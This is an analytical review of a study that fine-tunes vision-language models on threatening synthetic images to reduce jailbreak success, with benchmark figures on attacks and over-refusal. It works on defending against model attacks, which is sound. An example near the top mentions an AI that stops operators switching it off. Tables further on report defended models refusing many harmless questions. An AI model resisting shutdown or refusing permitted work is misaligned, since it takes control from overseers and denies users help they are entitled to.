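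In an invented example, the search for "AI control problem" returns an abstract about an AI system that runs an electricity grid and learns to prevent its operators from switching it off. The software picks the documentary style and an industrial setting. GPT-4o-mini then writes a prompt for an image of a power station's control room at night, with ominous red light and a surveillance camera above an empty chair, and Doubao generates the image.

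The picture can't show that an AI system has resisted being switched off. Only an empty room and an uneasy mood remain from the abstract. The real pictures are mostly stylised scenes like this, not photographs of weapons, drugs or forged documents, so the training data share little subject matter with the safety tests, which include requests for help with making weapons or drugs.

### Neutral questions and answers

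Each picture gets six questions drawn from 16 templates. Some ask what the picture shows or what seems to be happening in it, and others ask what such a place is used for. A few are more open, such as "What does this remind you of?"

GPT-4o-mini also writes the answers, which average 85 words. In the control-room example, the question might be "What elements are present in the image?" and the answer might begin:

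> The image shows a control room with a row of screens along one wall and an empty chair in front of them. A camera hangs from the ceiling, and red light falls across the desk.

The picture, the question and this answer form one training example. It doesn't mention AI, danger or the operators who lost control.

GPT-4o-mini writes the answer from the image prompt and is not given the finished picture. If the prompt mentions a camera and Doubao leaves it out of the picture, the model being trained still learns to report one. The prompt's loaded wording could also appear in the answer, so a filter checks every pair.

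For this filter, GPT-4o-mini rates each question and answer from 0 to 10 for neutrality, clarity and consistency. Words such as "dangerous", "risky", "threat" and "warning" count against neutrality. The team discards a pair if its overall score is below 6 or if GPT-4o-mini recommends discarding it. A pair marked "revise" can still pass.

The filter may let some loaded wording through. In the sample output that Yang and colleagues print, the overall score matches the average of the three ratings. If this holds generally, a pair rated 2 for neutrality and 8 on each of the other two measures would score 6, which is high enough to keep it unless GPT-4o-mini recommends discarding it. The filter can also penalise accurate descriptions, because "warning" is on the list of problem words and some of the pictures contain red warning signs.

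The data set has 4,200 pairs, exactly six for each picture. Either the filter rejected nothing, the team replaced the rejected pairs, or 4,200 is the count before filtering.

### Fine-tuning on descriptions

The team fine-tuned the language model with LoRA at rank 128 for five epochs, or complete passes through the data, and kept the image encoder frozen. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this rank means training 1,048,576 numbers, about 6% as many as the matrix contains. Gulati and Raval used the same rank for their most misaligned model, so fine-tuning at this rank can change a model's behaviour well beyond its training subject.

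The training makes each target answer more likely, as in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning on refusals of medical questions. VSFA trains the model on 4,200 pairs over five epochs, or 21,000 training examples in total. The target in each pair is a description, so any increase in refusals afterwards can't come from training directly on refusals.

### AdaShield and VLGuard

The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yang and colleagues tested each model with no defence, with AdaShield, after VSFA training, and after fine-tuning on VLGuard's labelled examples.

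AdaShield, from 2024, requires no fine-tuning. It puts a written safety instruction, P, in front of the user's request, Q:

Q̂ = P ⊕ Q

The symbol ⊕ means joining the two texts. The instruction tells the model to check the picture and the request for harmful content, reply "I am sorry" if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally.

An appendix to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with several turns, describes two versions of AdaShield. AdaShield-S uses the same handwritten instruction for every request. For AdaShield-A, a second language model uses a small set of malicious examples to rewrite this instruction into a pool of instructions for different kinds of attack. AdaShield-A then chooses the instruction that best fits each new request. If the request doesn't resemble any of the attacks, it can leave the instruction out.

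Yang and colleagues call AdaShield's instruction "static", which suggests that they used AdaShield-S. The choice of version affects how often a model refuses harmless requests, because AdaShield-A could have skipped the warning for many of them.

### Attack success

The team measured attack success on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and questions from Zhang and colleagues' preference data set, SPA-VL. They used GPT-4o to check whether each answer complied with the harmful request.

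Without a defence, the four models' average attack success rates over the three tests ranged from 38.77% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 68.71% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. After VSFA training, the averages ranged from 14.18% to 23.76%. The drop is large given that the training data contained no refusals, but the trained models still complied with roughly one in seven to one in four harmful requests.

The averages for VSFA and VLGuard differed by only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, whereas chance alone could move a rate of 15% on FigStep's 500 requests by about three points either way. But VLGuard did better on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench for all four models, while VSFA did better on SPA-VL. Without SPA-VL, VLGuard would have the lower average for every model.

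VLGuard trains models to object to visibly harmful pictures, which may help less on SPA-VL because, according to Yang and colleagues, the harm there often lies in how the picture relates to the question. They give a similar reason for AdaShield's poor results on SPA-VL. AdaShield's instruction makes the model look for harmful content in the picture, which works well on FigStep because the harmful words are written in the picture. On FigStep, AdaShield had a lower attack success rate than VSFA, but its rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 12.40%, higher than VLGuard's 8.80%.

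These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier results. Zong and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0% on FigStep after training LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLGuard, and Wang and colleagues found the same. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), which compared attacks and defences on several models, also reported much better results for AdaShield on MM-SafetyBench. AdaShield-S reduced the attack success rate from 27% to 1.5% for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 34.5% to 0.5% for LLaVA-v1.6.

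This may be partly because the answers were judged differently. Wang and colleagues counted refusal phrases, while GPT-4o evaluated the answers in the VSFA tests. Both existing defences may also have been set up less favourably in the VSFA tests than in the earlier work. If so, the close match between VSFA and VLGuard would be weaker evidence of how good VSFA is.

The starting rates also seem high. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmless answers to about 97% of MM-SafetyBench requests without extra training. If its attack success rate on that benchmark had been only 3% in the VSFA tests, its rates on the other two would have had to average about 57% to produce the overall average of 38.77%. GPT-4o probably counted more answers as compliant than Wu and colleagues' safety classifier did.

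### How helpful are the refusals?

*Oyster-I* (2025) argues that a model should respond to a dangerous request by explaining the danger and offering something safer, rather than refusing with a bare apology, because some people who make risky requests are looking for help and don't intend to harm anyone. For example, someone who asks about a lethal dose may be in distress, and a bare refusal offers them no help.

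Yang and colleagues take their Constructive Score from that work. GPT-4o rates an answer on five qualities: politeness, willingness to help, task completion, logical flow and richness of information. They report that models with VSFA scored highest, followed by those trained on VLGuard, with AdaShield last. AdaShield's result is unsurprising, since its instruction tells the model to reply "I am sorry", which they say scores near zero on all five qualities. (Near zero for politeness seems harsh for an apology.)

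The five qualities do not include safety. A polite, complete and well-organised guide to forging an identity card could do well on all of them, so a high Constructive Score is a good result only if the attack success rate is low. A model could score higher because it complies more often. Averaging the score over refusals alone would avoid this problem.

According to Yang and colleagues, the trained models explain risks and suggest safer alternatives when they refuse. The wording they quote is an example of what a model "might say", so it doesn't show how often this happens. VSFA's training answers contain no refusals to imitate, so the explanations probably come from the models' earlier safety training. The team also says that VLGuard doesn't teach a model to refuse constructively, but many of VLGuard's target answers do give reasons. VLGuard's lower score may be due more to the tone or length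 of those answers.

### Harmless questions

To measure over-refusal, the team used MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability with harmless questions about pictures. It covers skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic. Higher totals mean better answers:

| Model | Defence | Harmless questions refused | MM-Vet total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AdaShield | 24.82% | 44.8 |
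| | VLGuard | 8.95% | 51.7 |
| | VSFA | 2.62% | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AdaShield | 26.15% | 42.7 |
| | VLGuard | 10.82% | 48.6 |
| | VSFA | 3.45% | 48.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | AdaShield | 30.85% | 24.2 |
| | VLGuard | 13.28% | 30.0 |
| | VSFA | 2.35% | 29.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AdaShield | 29.36% | 20.5 |
| | VLGuard | 12.65% | 23.9 |
| | VSFA | 1.82% | 24.3 |

VSFA's clearest advantage is that the trained models refuse fewer harmless questions. After VLGuard training, the models refused about three to seven times as many harmless questions as after VSFA training, though attack success rates were nearly the same. With AdaShield, the models refused at least a quarter of harmless questions, except for Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused just under a quarter.

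The table has no row for the models without a defence. It shows that VSFA leads to fewer needless refusals than the other two methods, but not whether VSFA raised or lowered the original rate. The totals also lack this baseline, so VSFA could have lowered a model's MM-Vet score by several points and still have matched VLGuard.

The totals are surprisingly close given how differently the models refused. If a refused question scores zero, LLaVA-v1.6-7B averaged about 34.6 on the questions it answered after VLGuard training, compared with 30.6 after VSFA training. VLGuard may have preserved the model's ability better, or the VLGuard-trained model may have refused mostly questions it would have got wrong.

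VSFA had the highest spatial score for all four models, 0.5 to 2.2 points ahead of VLGuard, but VLGuard scored higher on recognition for both Qwen models. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on threatening pictures improves a model's visual understanding, because VSFA did well on both kinds of question. Without scores for the original models, we can't tell whether the training improved either score.

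MM-Vet is also an easy test of over-refusal, because most of its questions have nothing to do with danger. MOSSBench would be a harder test, because its requests look dangerous but are harmless. VSFA could plausibly make a model less likely to refuse harmless questions about frightening pictures, since it trains the model to answer them, but MM-Vet can't test this.

VLGuard's high refusal rates may also depend on how Yang and colleagues trained with it. In Zong and colleagues' tests, adding ordinary examples to the training data greatly reduced needless refusals. If Yang and colleagues used only the labelled examples, a fairer comparison would add ordinary ones and would probably show fewer needless refusals.

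VSFA training seems to do little damage to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's knowledge. The model's reported accuracy fell from 68.52% to 68.13% on MMLU, a text test covering 57 subjects, and from 50.56% to 50.11% on MMMU, which has college-level questions with pictures. The researchers describe the MMLU change as within the range that Zong and colleagues found for VLGuard, −0.08 to +1.79 points, but a fall of 0.39 points is slightly outside that range.

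### Sixty pictures for Gemma and Llama

The four main models belong to only two families, Qwen and LLaVA. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained two models with different image encoders and language models, using just 60 pictures for each. They tested both on FigStep:

| Model | Parameters | Attack success before | After VSFA with 60 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 37.0% | 7.2% |
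| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11 billion | 49.8% | 17.6% |

Of FigStep's 500 requests, Gemma complied with 36 instead of 185, and Llama with 88 instead of 249. These drops are far too large to be chance, and they make it unlikely that the effect is specific to Qwen or LLaVA. Sixty pictures with six questions each give about 360 training examples, so the method can work with very little data, at least on this test.

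FigStep can't show whether these two models became more careful about harm in general. As with Wang and colleagues' models, the improvement could come from refusing any image with this layout, and a reply that only describes the lettering would also count as safe. It is especially important to test Llama on harmless text in the same layout, because Ma and colleagues found that a different kind of safety training made Llama-3.2-11B-Vision refuse nearly everything.

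### Limits the developers acknowledge

Yang and colleagues list several limitations in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*. The method assumes that visual exposure alone can shape a model's behaviour. The training images are all synthetic and show stylised threats instead of real weapons or dangerous situations. Nobody yet knows whether photographs of real threats would work better or worse. The images also follow particular cultural conventions. For example, many films use red light and a watching camera to suggest danger, but a model trained mostly on other material may not have learned those associations.

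They also say that they tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The runs on Gemma and Llama extend this range to 4–11 billion, but only for FigStep. Much larger models, which often start with more safety training, remain untested. The three safety benchmarks all concern attempts to get harmful help, so the results don't cover social bias or misinformation.

The last limitation is that GPT-4o judged every answer in the safety tests, and the team accepts that its biases could affect the results. The Constructive Score seems especially likely to be affected, because VSFA's models learned from answers written by GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o may favour prose like that of a closely related model. The same bias could also raise VLGuard's score, since its answers came from GPT-4V, so the bias would better explain AdaShield's low score than VSFA's lead over VLGuard. It would help to measure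 the bias if people rated a sample of the answers without knowing which method produced each one.

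## Do the results show that the threat images are the cause?

VSFA training made models comply with far fewer harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the threatening images. But the training also used thousands of answers written by GPT-4o-mini and gave the models a lot of practice at describing images. Either could have changed how the models respond to harmful requests.

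### The case for the pictures

The team trained each of its four main models on three sets of data: threatening pictures with neutral questions, text-only safety data, and a mixture of the two. Training on the picture data alone gave the lowest attack success rate on all four models, 4 to 7 percentage points below the mixture. This is surprising because the picture data contained no explicit refusals, and adding them in the mixture should have helped if a model needs examples of refusing.

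Yang and colleagues also tested whether the pictures' visual style matters. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B 12 times, each time on 50 pictures in a single style. The untrained model complied with 35.6% of FigStep requests, and the trained versions complied with between 11.2% and 13.7%. Photorealistic pictures (12.8%) and abstract ones (12.6%) worked almost equally well. They conclude that the effect comes from what a picture depicts, not from its style.

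In another experiment, they replaced GPT-4o-mini, which writes both the image prompts and the answers, with a stronger model. Each writer produced prompts for 60 pictures and about 360 questions and answers. Doubao drew all the pictures, and the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each set:

| Writer of the prompts and answers | Average answer length | FigStep attack success after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
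| GPT-4o-mini | 659 characters | 12.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1,322 characters | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 | 769 characters | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,467 characters | 28.8% |

The researchers found that GPT-4o-mini's prompts were short and named specific things, such as red warning signs and surveillance cameras. GPT-5's were more abstract, Claude's combined threatening elements with reassuring ones, and Gemini's had too much detail. They think the pictures from the last three models' prompts were less menacing and therefore had a weaker effect. Of all their experiments, this comparison comes closest to varying the amount of threat.

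They also looked for the persona inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split its activations into latents:

1. They ran MM-SafetyBench requests through the original model and the VSFA-trained one, and averaged each latent's value over the words of the answer.
2. They subtracted the original model's values from the trained model's and kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most.
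3. They steered with each of these, and selected latents that made the original model safer when added and the trained model less safe when subtracted. Eight passed both tests.
4. To interpret a latent, they compared its direction with the model's vectors for individual words.

The strongest latent, number 12, pointed towards words such as "warning", "caution" and "refuse". Adding it to the original model lowered the attack success rate by 18%, and removing it from the trained model raised the rate by 14%. Yang and colleagues call this the safety-oriented persona latent.

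Earlier studies have often found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, as Wang and colleagues note. Their own training data greatly improved safety, even though it contained no refusals. That improvement needs an explanation, and threat is the most obvious thing the pictures have in common.

### The missing run with harmless pictures

None of these experiments trained a model on harmless pictures with the same kinds of questions and answers. Yang and colleagues could have searched for abstracts about gardening, left words such as "ominous" out of the image prompts, and kept everything else the same. If a model trained on 60 pictures of gardens also complied with only 12% of FigStep requests, the threatening content would be irrelevant, but if it still complied with 35% or more, the evidence that threatening pictures are the cause would be much stronger.

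The 12 styles can't replace this test, because every style had threatening subjects. The researchers conclude that the subject matters, but they never replaced the threatening subjects with harmless ones. We would also expect nearly equal results if the pictures had no effect and the improvement came from something else in the training.

The size of the test limits how much the differences between styles can mean. For a rate p measured on n requests, the usual 95% margin of error is

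1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With FigStep's 500 requests, the 95% margin of error is 4.2 percentage points either way for the untrained model's 35.6%, and 2.9 points for 12.5%, the average of the 12 styles. The drop after training is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2.5-point gap between the best and worst styles could easily be.

Six of the 12 style results, including 13.1% and 13.7%, could not have come from a single pass through 500 requests, which can only give multiples of 0.2%. They may be averages over repeated tests, or the researchers may have used a different number of requests.

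Training the same model twice can give different results, and the margin of error doesn't cover that variation. The 12 style runs are almost repeats of one another, and their results vary so little that chance differences between training runs probably don't explain why GPT-4o-mini's data worked so much better than the other writers' data.

### Text training is a poor comparison

Yang and colleagues say that text-only training does worse because it changes only the language model and leaves the visual pathway unchanged. But VSFA also freezes the image encoder and trains only the language model. VSFA differs in that the language model processes image vectors during training, which it would also do if the images showed gardens instead of threats.

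The two data sets also have different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pictures. A closer comparison would use VSFA's 4,200 questions and answers with the pictures removed. Lu and colleagues had already found that text-only safety training transfers less well to images than training with synthetic embeddings.

The poor result for the mixture has at least two possible explanations. Yang and colleagues think that explicit refusals compete with the caution the model learns from the pictures. But in the mixture, all the refusals come without a picture and every request with a picture gets a cooperative answer, so the model could have learned to answer when there is a picture. This is the compliance bias that Wang and colleagues describe. The proportions may also matter, if the mixture contained fewer pictures than the image-only set.

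### Menacing words in the answers

The training text could also have conveyed threat. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers from image prompts containing words such as "ominous", "dystopian" and "menacing", and none of these three is among the filter's published examples of loaded words.

The neutrality rule also applies mostly to the questions, which must not hint at an answer. Some still call for a judgement, such as the template "What impression does this environment give you?" A natural answer for the control room with the red light and the surveillance camera is that it feels tense and oppressive. That answer contains none of the listed words, so it could pass the filter.

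If many answers are like this, the model learns to write about menace as well as process pictures of it. The source abstracts are about AI safety, so some answers might mention an AI system that has escaped control. VSFA would then be closer to the experiments of Tice and colleagues, who trained models on documents about AI. Counting mood words and mentions of AI in the 4,200 answers would be a simple first check.

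### What else changed with the writer?

The comparison between GPT-4o-mini and the stronger models has a similar problem, because each model wrote both the image prompts and the training answers. GPT-4o-mini's pictures may have been less menacing, as Yang and colleagues believe, but its answers were different too. To separate the effects of pictures and answers, they could have paired GPT-4o-mini's pictures with GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5's pictures with GPT-4o-mini's answers. They could also have asked people to rate how threatening each picture looked, without telling them which model wrote the prompt.

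Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's data might also help because its concise answers train the model to respond briefly, which makes short refusals easier. This explanation doesn't depend on threat, so short answers about harmless pictures should have the same effect. Brevity can't explain everything, since GPT-5's answers were only 110 characters longer on average but its data worked much less well. The explanation also fits poorly with the claim that VSFA's models explain risks and offer alternatives when they refuse, which takes more words.

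The writer and style experiments are also hard to reconcile. The researchers attribute a gap of at least 10 percentage points to a weaker atmosphere in the other writers' pictures. Yet "casual" pictures and technical illustrations gave results within about 2 points of those for cinematic pictures, though they seem likely to be less menacing. Perhaps Doubao made all the styles equally frightening. Otherwise, something besides atmosphere must have made GPT-4o-mini's data more effective.

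### Describing a request instead of carrying it out

VSFA trains the model on 4,200 examples of responding to a picture by describing it. If the trained model is asked to fill in the list in a FigStep image, it might therefore reply that the image shows a title and three empty numbered lines. GPT-4o would probably count this reply as safe because it doesn't help with the harmful request, even though the model may not have recognised any danger.

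A habit of describing pictures could produce all three of VSFA's main advantages. The attack success rate would fall, the model would rarely refuse a harmless question, and its polite, orderly descriptions could get a high Constructive Score.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The trained models answered MM-Vet questions that required arithmetic or reading text about as well as the VLGuard-trained models did, so they can't have been describing every picture regardless of the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on knowledge tests also hardly changed. But MM-Vet's questions are specific and about ordinary pictures, and a habit of describing pictures could be stronger when the text is only a general instruction about what is in the image, as in FigStep.

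Compliance bias makes VSFA's results harder to explain, since training a model on 4,200 more cooperative answers should not make it safer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B five times with increasing numbers of refusals and found that defending against FigStep required a larger share of refusals than defending against MM-SafetyBench. VSFA's data contain no refusals, yet training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them cut the success rate of FigStep attacks by two thirds.

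Wang and colleagues may be wrong about the need for refusals. Or their account may apply to LLaVA and not to Qwen, though that can't fully explain the conflict, because VSFA also improved LLaVA-1.5-7B. The difference in how the two teams count successful attacks might explain it. Wang and colleagues' phrase matching would count a description of an empty list as harmful, while GPT-4o would probably count it as safe. If VSFA's models still did well under phrase matching, they would have to be refusing.

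It would also help to know how often the models refuse harmless questions. A model trained with VSFA should refuse them at least as often as before if the training makes it more vigilant, and less often if the training strengthens its compliance bias. The MM-Vet results can't settle this because they don't include the untrained models.

### What latent 12 can show

The steering results are good evidence that latent 12 affects how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B complies with harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about why VSFA training works.

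The method for finding the latents would probably find similar ones after any training that makes a model refuse more. The researchers averaged activations over each model's own answer, and refusals contain more words such as "harmful" and "cannot". The activations of latents connected to those words would rise whether the model had trained on threatening pictures, VLGuard or refusals of medical questions. Latent 12 might therefore be a result of the refusals and not their original cause, although adding it can also make the model refuse.

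The researchers then chose the latents by their effect on safety, so the ones they report were bound to show one. If they used the same requests to choose the latents and to measure them, the reported effects are probably too large, because some latents would have passed partly by luck. If 1,000 latents had no real effect and each had a 5% chance of passing each of two independent tests, two or three would still pass both on average. An effect as large as latent 12's is unlikely to be luck alone, but the effects of the weaker latents are less certain.

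The size of its effect is also unclear, because a change of 18% could mean 18 percentage points or 18% of the original model's attack success rate. If that rate were 35.6%, the drop would leave 17.6% in the first case and 29.2% in the second.

A few comparisons would tell us more:

- Subtracting latent 12 from the untrained model. If this also raised the attack success rate by about 14%, the latent would be part of the model's ordinary refusals and VSFA need not have created a new tendency.
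- Repeating the search on a model trained on harmless pictures. If latent 12 rose there too, it couldn't be specific to threats.
- Adding a random direction of the same size, as Wei and colleagues did in their work on representation shifts. This would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations.

The eight latents also don't clearly form a single persona. Yang and colleagues interpret them as separate patterns, including recognising risk, refusing politely, explaining the refusal and suggesting an alternative. These could all belong to one cautious character, or be separate habits that usually appear together when a safety-trained model refuses.

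A cautious character should also affect conversations without images, but all three of VSFA's safety benchmarks use images. A text test like the one Wang and colleagues used, with harmful questions and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, would show whether the caution carries over. If it doesn't, the training more likely changed how the model handles images.

### Results that don't match other studies

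Several of the figures in the VSFA tests are far from what other teams found with the same models and benchmarks:

| Attack success or harmful answers | VSFA tests | Other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B as released, MM-SafetyBench | 38.63% | 3.01% (Wu and colleagues) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B as released, SPA-VL | 45.28% | 0.38% (Wu and colleagues) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B after VLGuard, MM-SafetyBench | 20.48% | 0.18% (Wang and colleagues) |
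| LLaVA-1.5-7B after VLGuard, FigStep | 8.80% | 0% (Wang and colleagues) |

The choice of judge is a likely reason for the difference on Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-4o checked whether an answer complied with the harmful intent, while Wu and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the answer itself was harmful. Wang and colleagues noticed a similar difference when they tried Llama Guard. The teams may also have used different questions, since MM-SafetyBench has several versions of each request and SPA-VL has easier and harder questions.

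If both teams used similar requests and the classifier was right, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only about 3 in 100 MM-SafetyBench requests before VSFA training, so VSFA could prevent very little real harm there. Most of VSFA's measured improvement would then come from answers that GPT-4o labeled as compliance but the classifier labeled harmless. Rating the same answers with both GPT-4o and the classifier, before and after VSFA training, would show whether this is the case.

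The VLGuard results are harder to explain by the choice of judge. Wang and colleagues got their 0.18% on MM-SafetyBench by phrase matching, so nearly every answer contained a refusal phrase. GPT-4o would find compliance in 20.48% of the same answers only if about one in five used a refusal phrase and then helped anyway.

The training setups may have differed, but the obvious difference, that Yang and colleagues may have trained on VLGuard without any ordinary examples, doesn't explain the results either. Leaving out those examples should have made their model refuse more harmful requests, not fewer. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLGuard without ordinary examples, the model's attack success rate was 0.05% on MM-SafetyBench and 0% on FigStep.

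Yang and colleagues' VLGuard model was both less safe than Wang and colleagues' version and more likely to refuse harmless questions. It refused 12.65% of the harmless MM-Vet questions, while Wang and colleagues' version refused 1% of the harmless requests in MMInstruct, although the two sets of questions differ. Too little training could explain the high attack success rate, but it should also have kept needless refusals low. Several differences in training and testing may have combined to produce both results.

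Chance can't explain the FigStep gap, because zero successful attacks in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, far below 8.80%. A poorly trained VLGuard model would make VSFA look better by comparison, but it wouldn't affect the drop from the untrained models to the VSFA-trained ones. The high starting rates for Qwen3-VL-8B matter more for judging the method.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

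Yang and colleagues link to their code on GitHub, so others can try to repeat the training. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication or a version of the experiment with harmless pictures. In a later paper, Wu and colleagues compared their training data with four other preference data sets, but not with VSFA.

Three additional training runs could separate the main explanations. These are the results each explanation predicts for the attack success rate, assuming that it is the only cause:

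| Training run | Threatening pictures | Menacing words in the answers | Practice at describing pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless pictures with plain descriptions | Little change | Little change | Large drop |
| VSFA's questions and answers without the pictures | Little change | Large drop | Little change |
| Threatening pictures, described in plain words by a model that never received the image prompts | Large drop | Little change | Large drop |

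The result could also fall in between. For example, if harmless pictures lowered FigStep's rate from 35.6% to 25%, practice at describing pictures would probably explain part of the improvement, and the threatening content would probably explain some of the rest.

The full VSFA training took three to four hours for the Qwen models on a single NVIDIA L20 graphics card. A run with 60 pictures uses less than a tenth of the data, so it should take well under an hour. A team could repeat each run several times to see how much the results vary.
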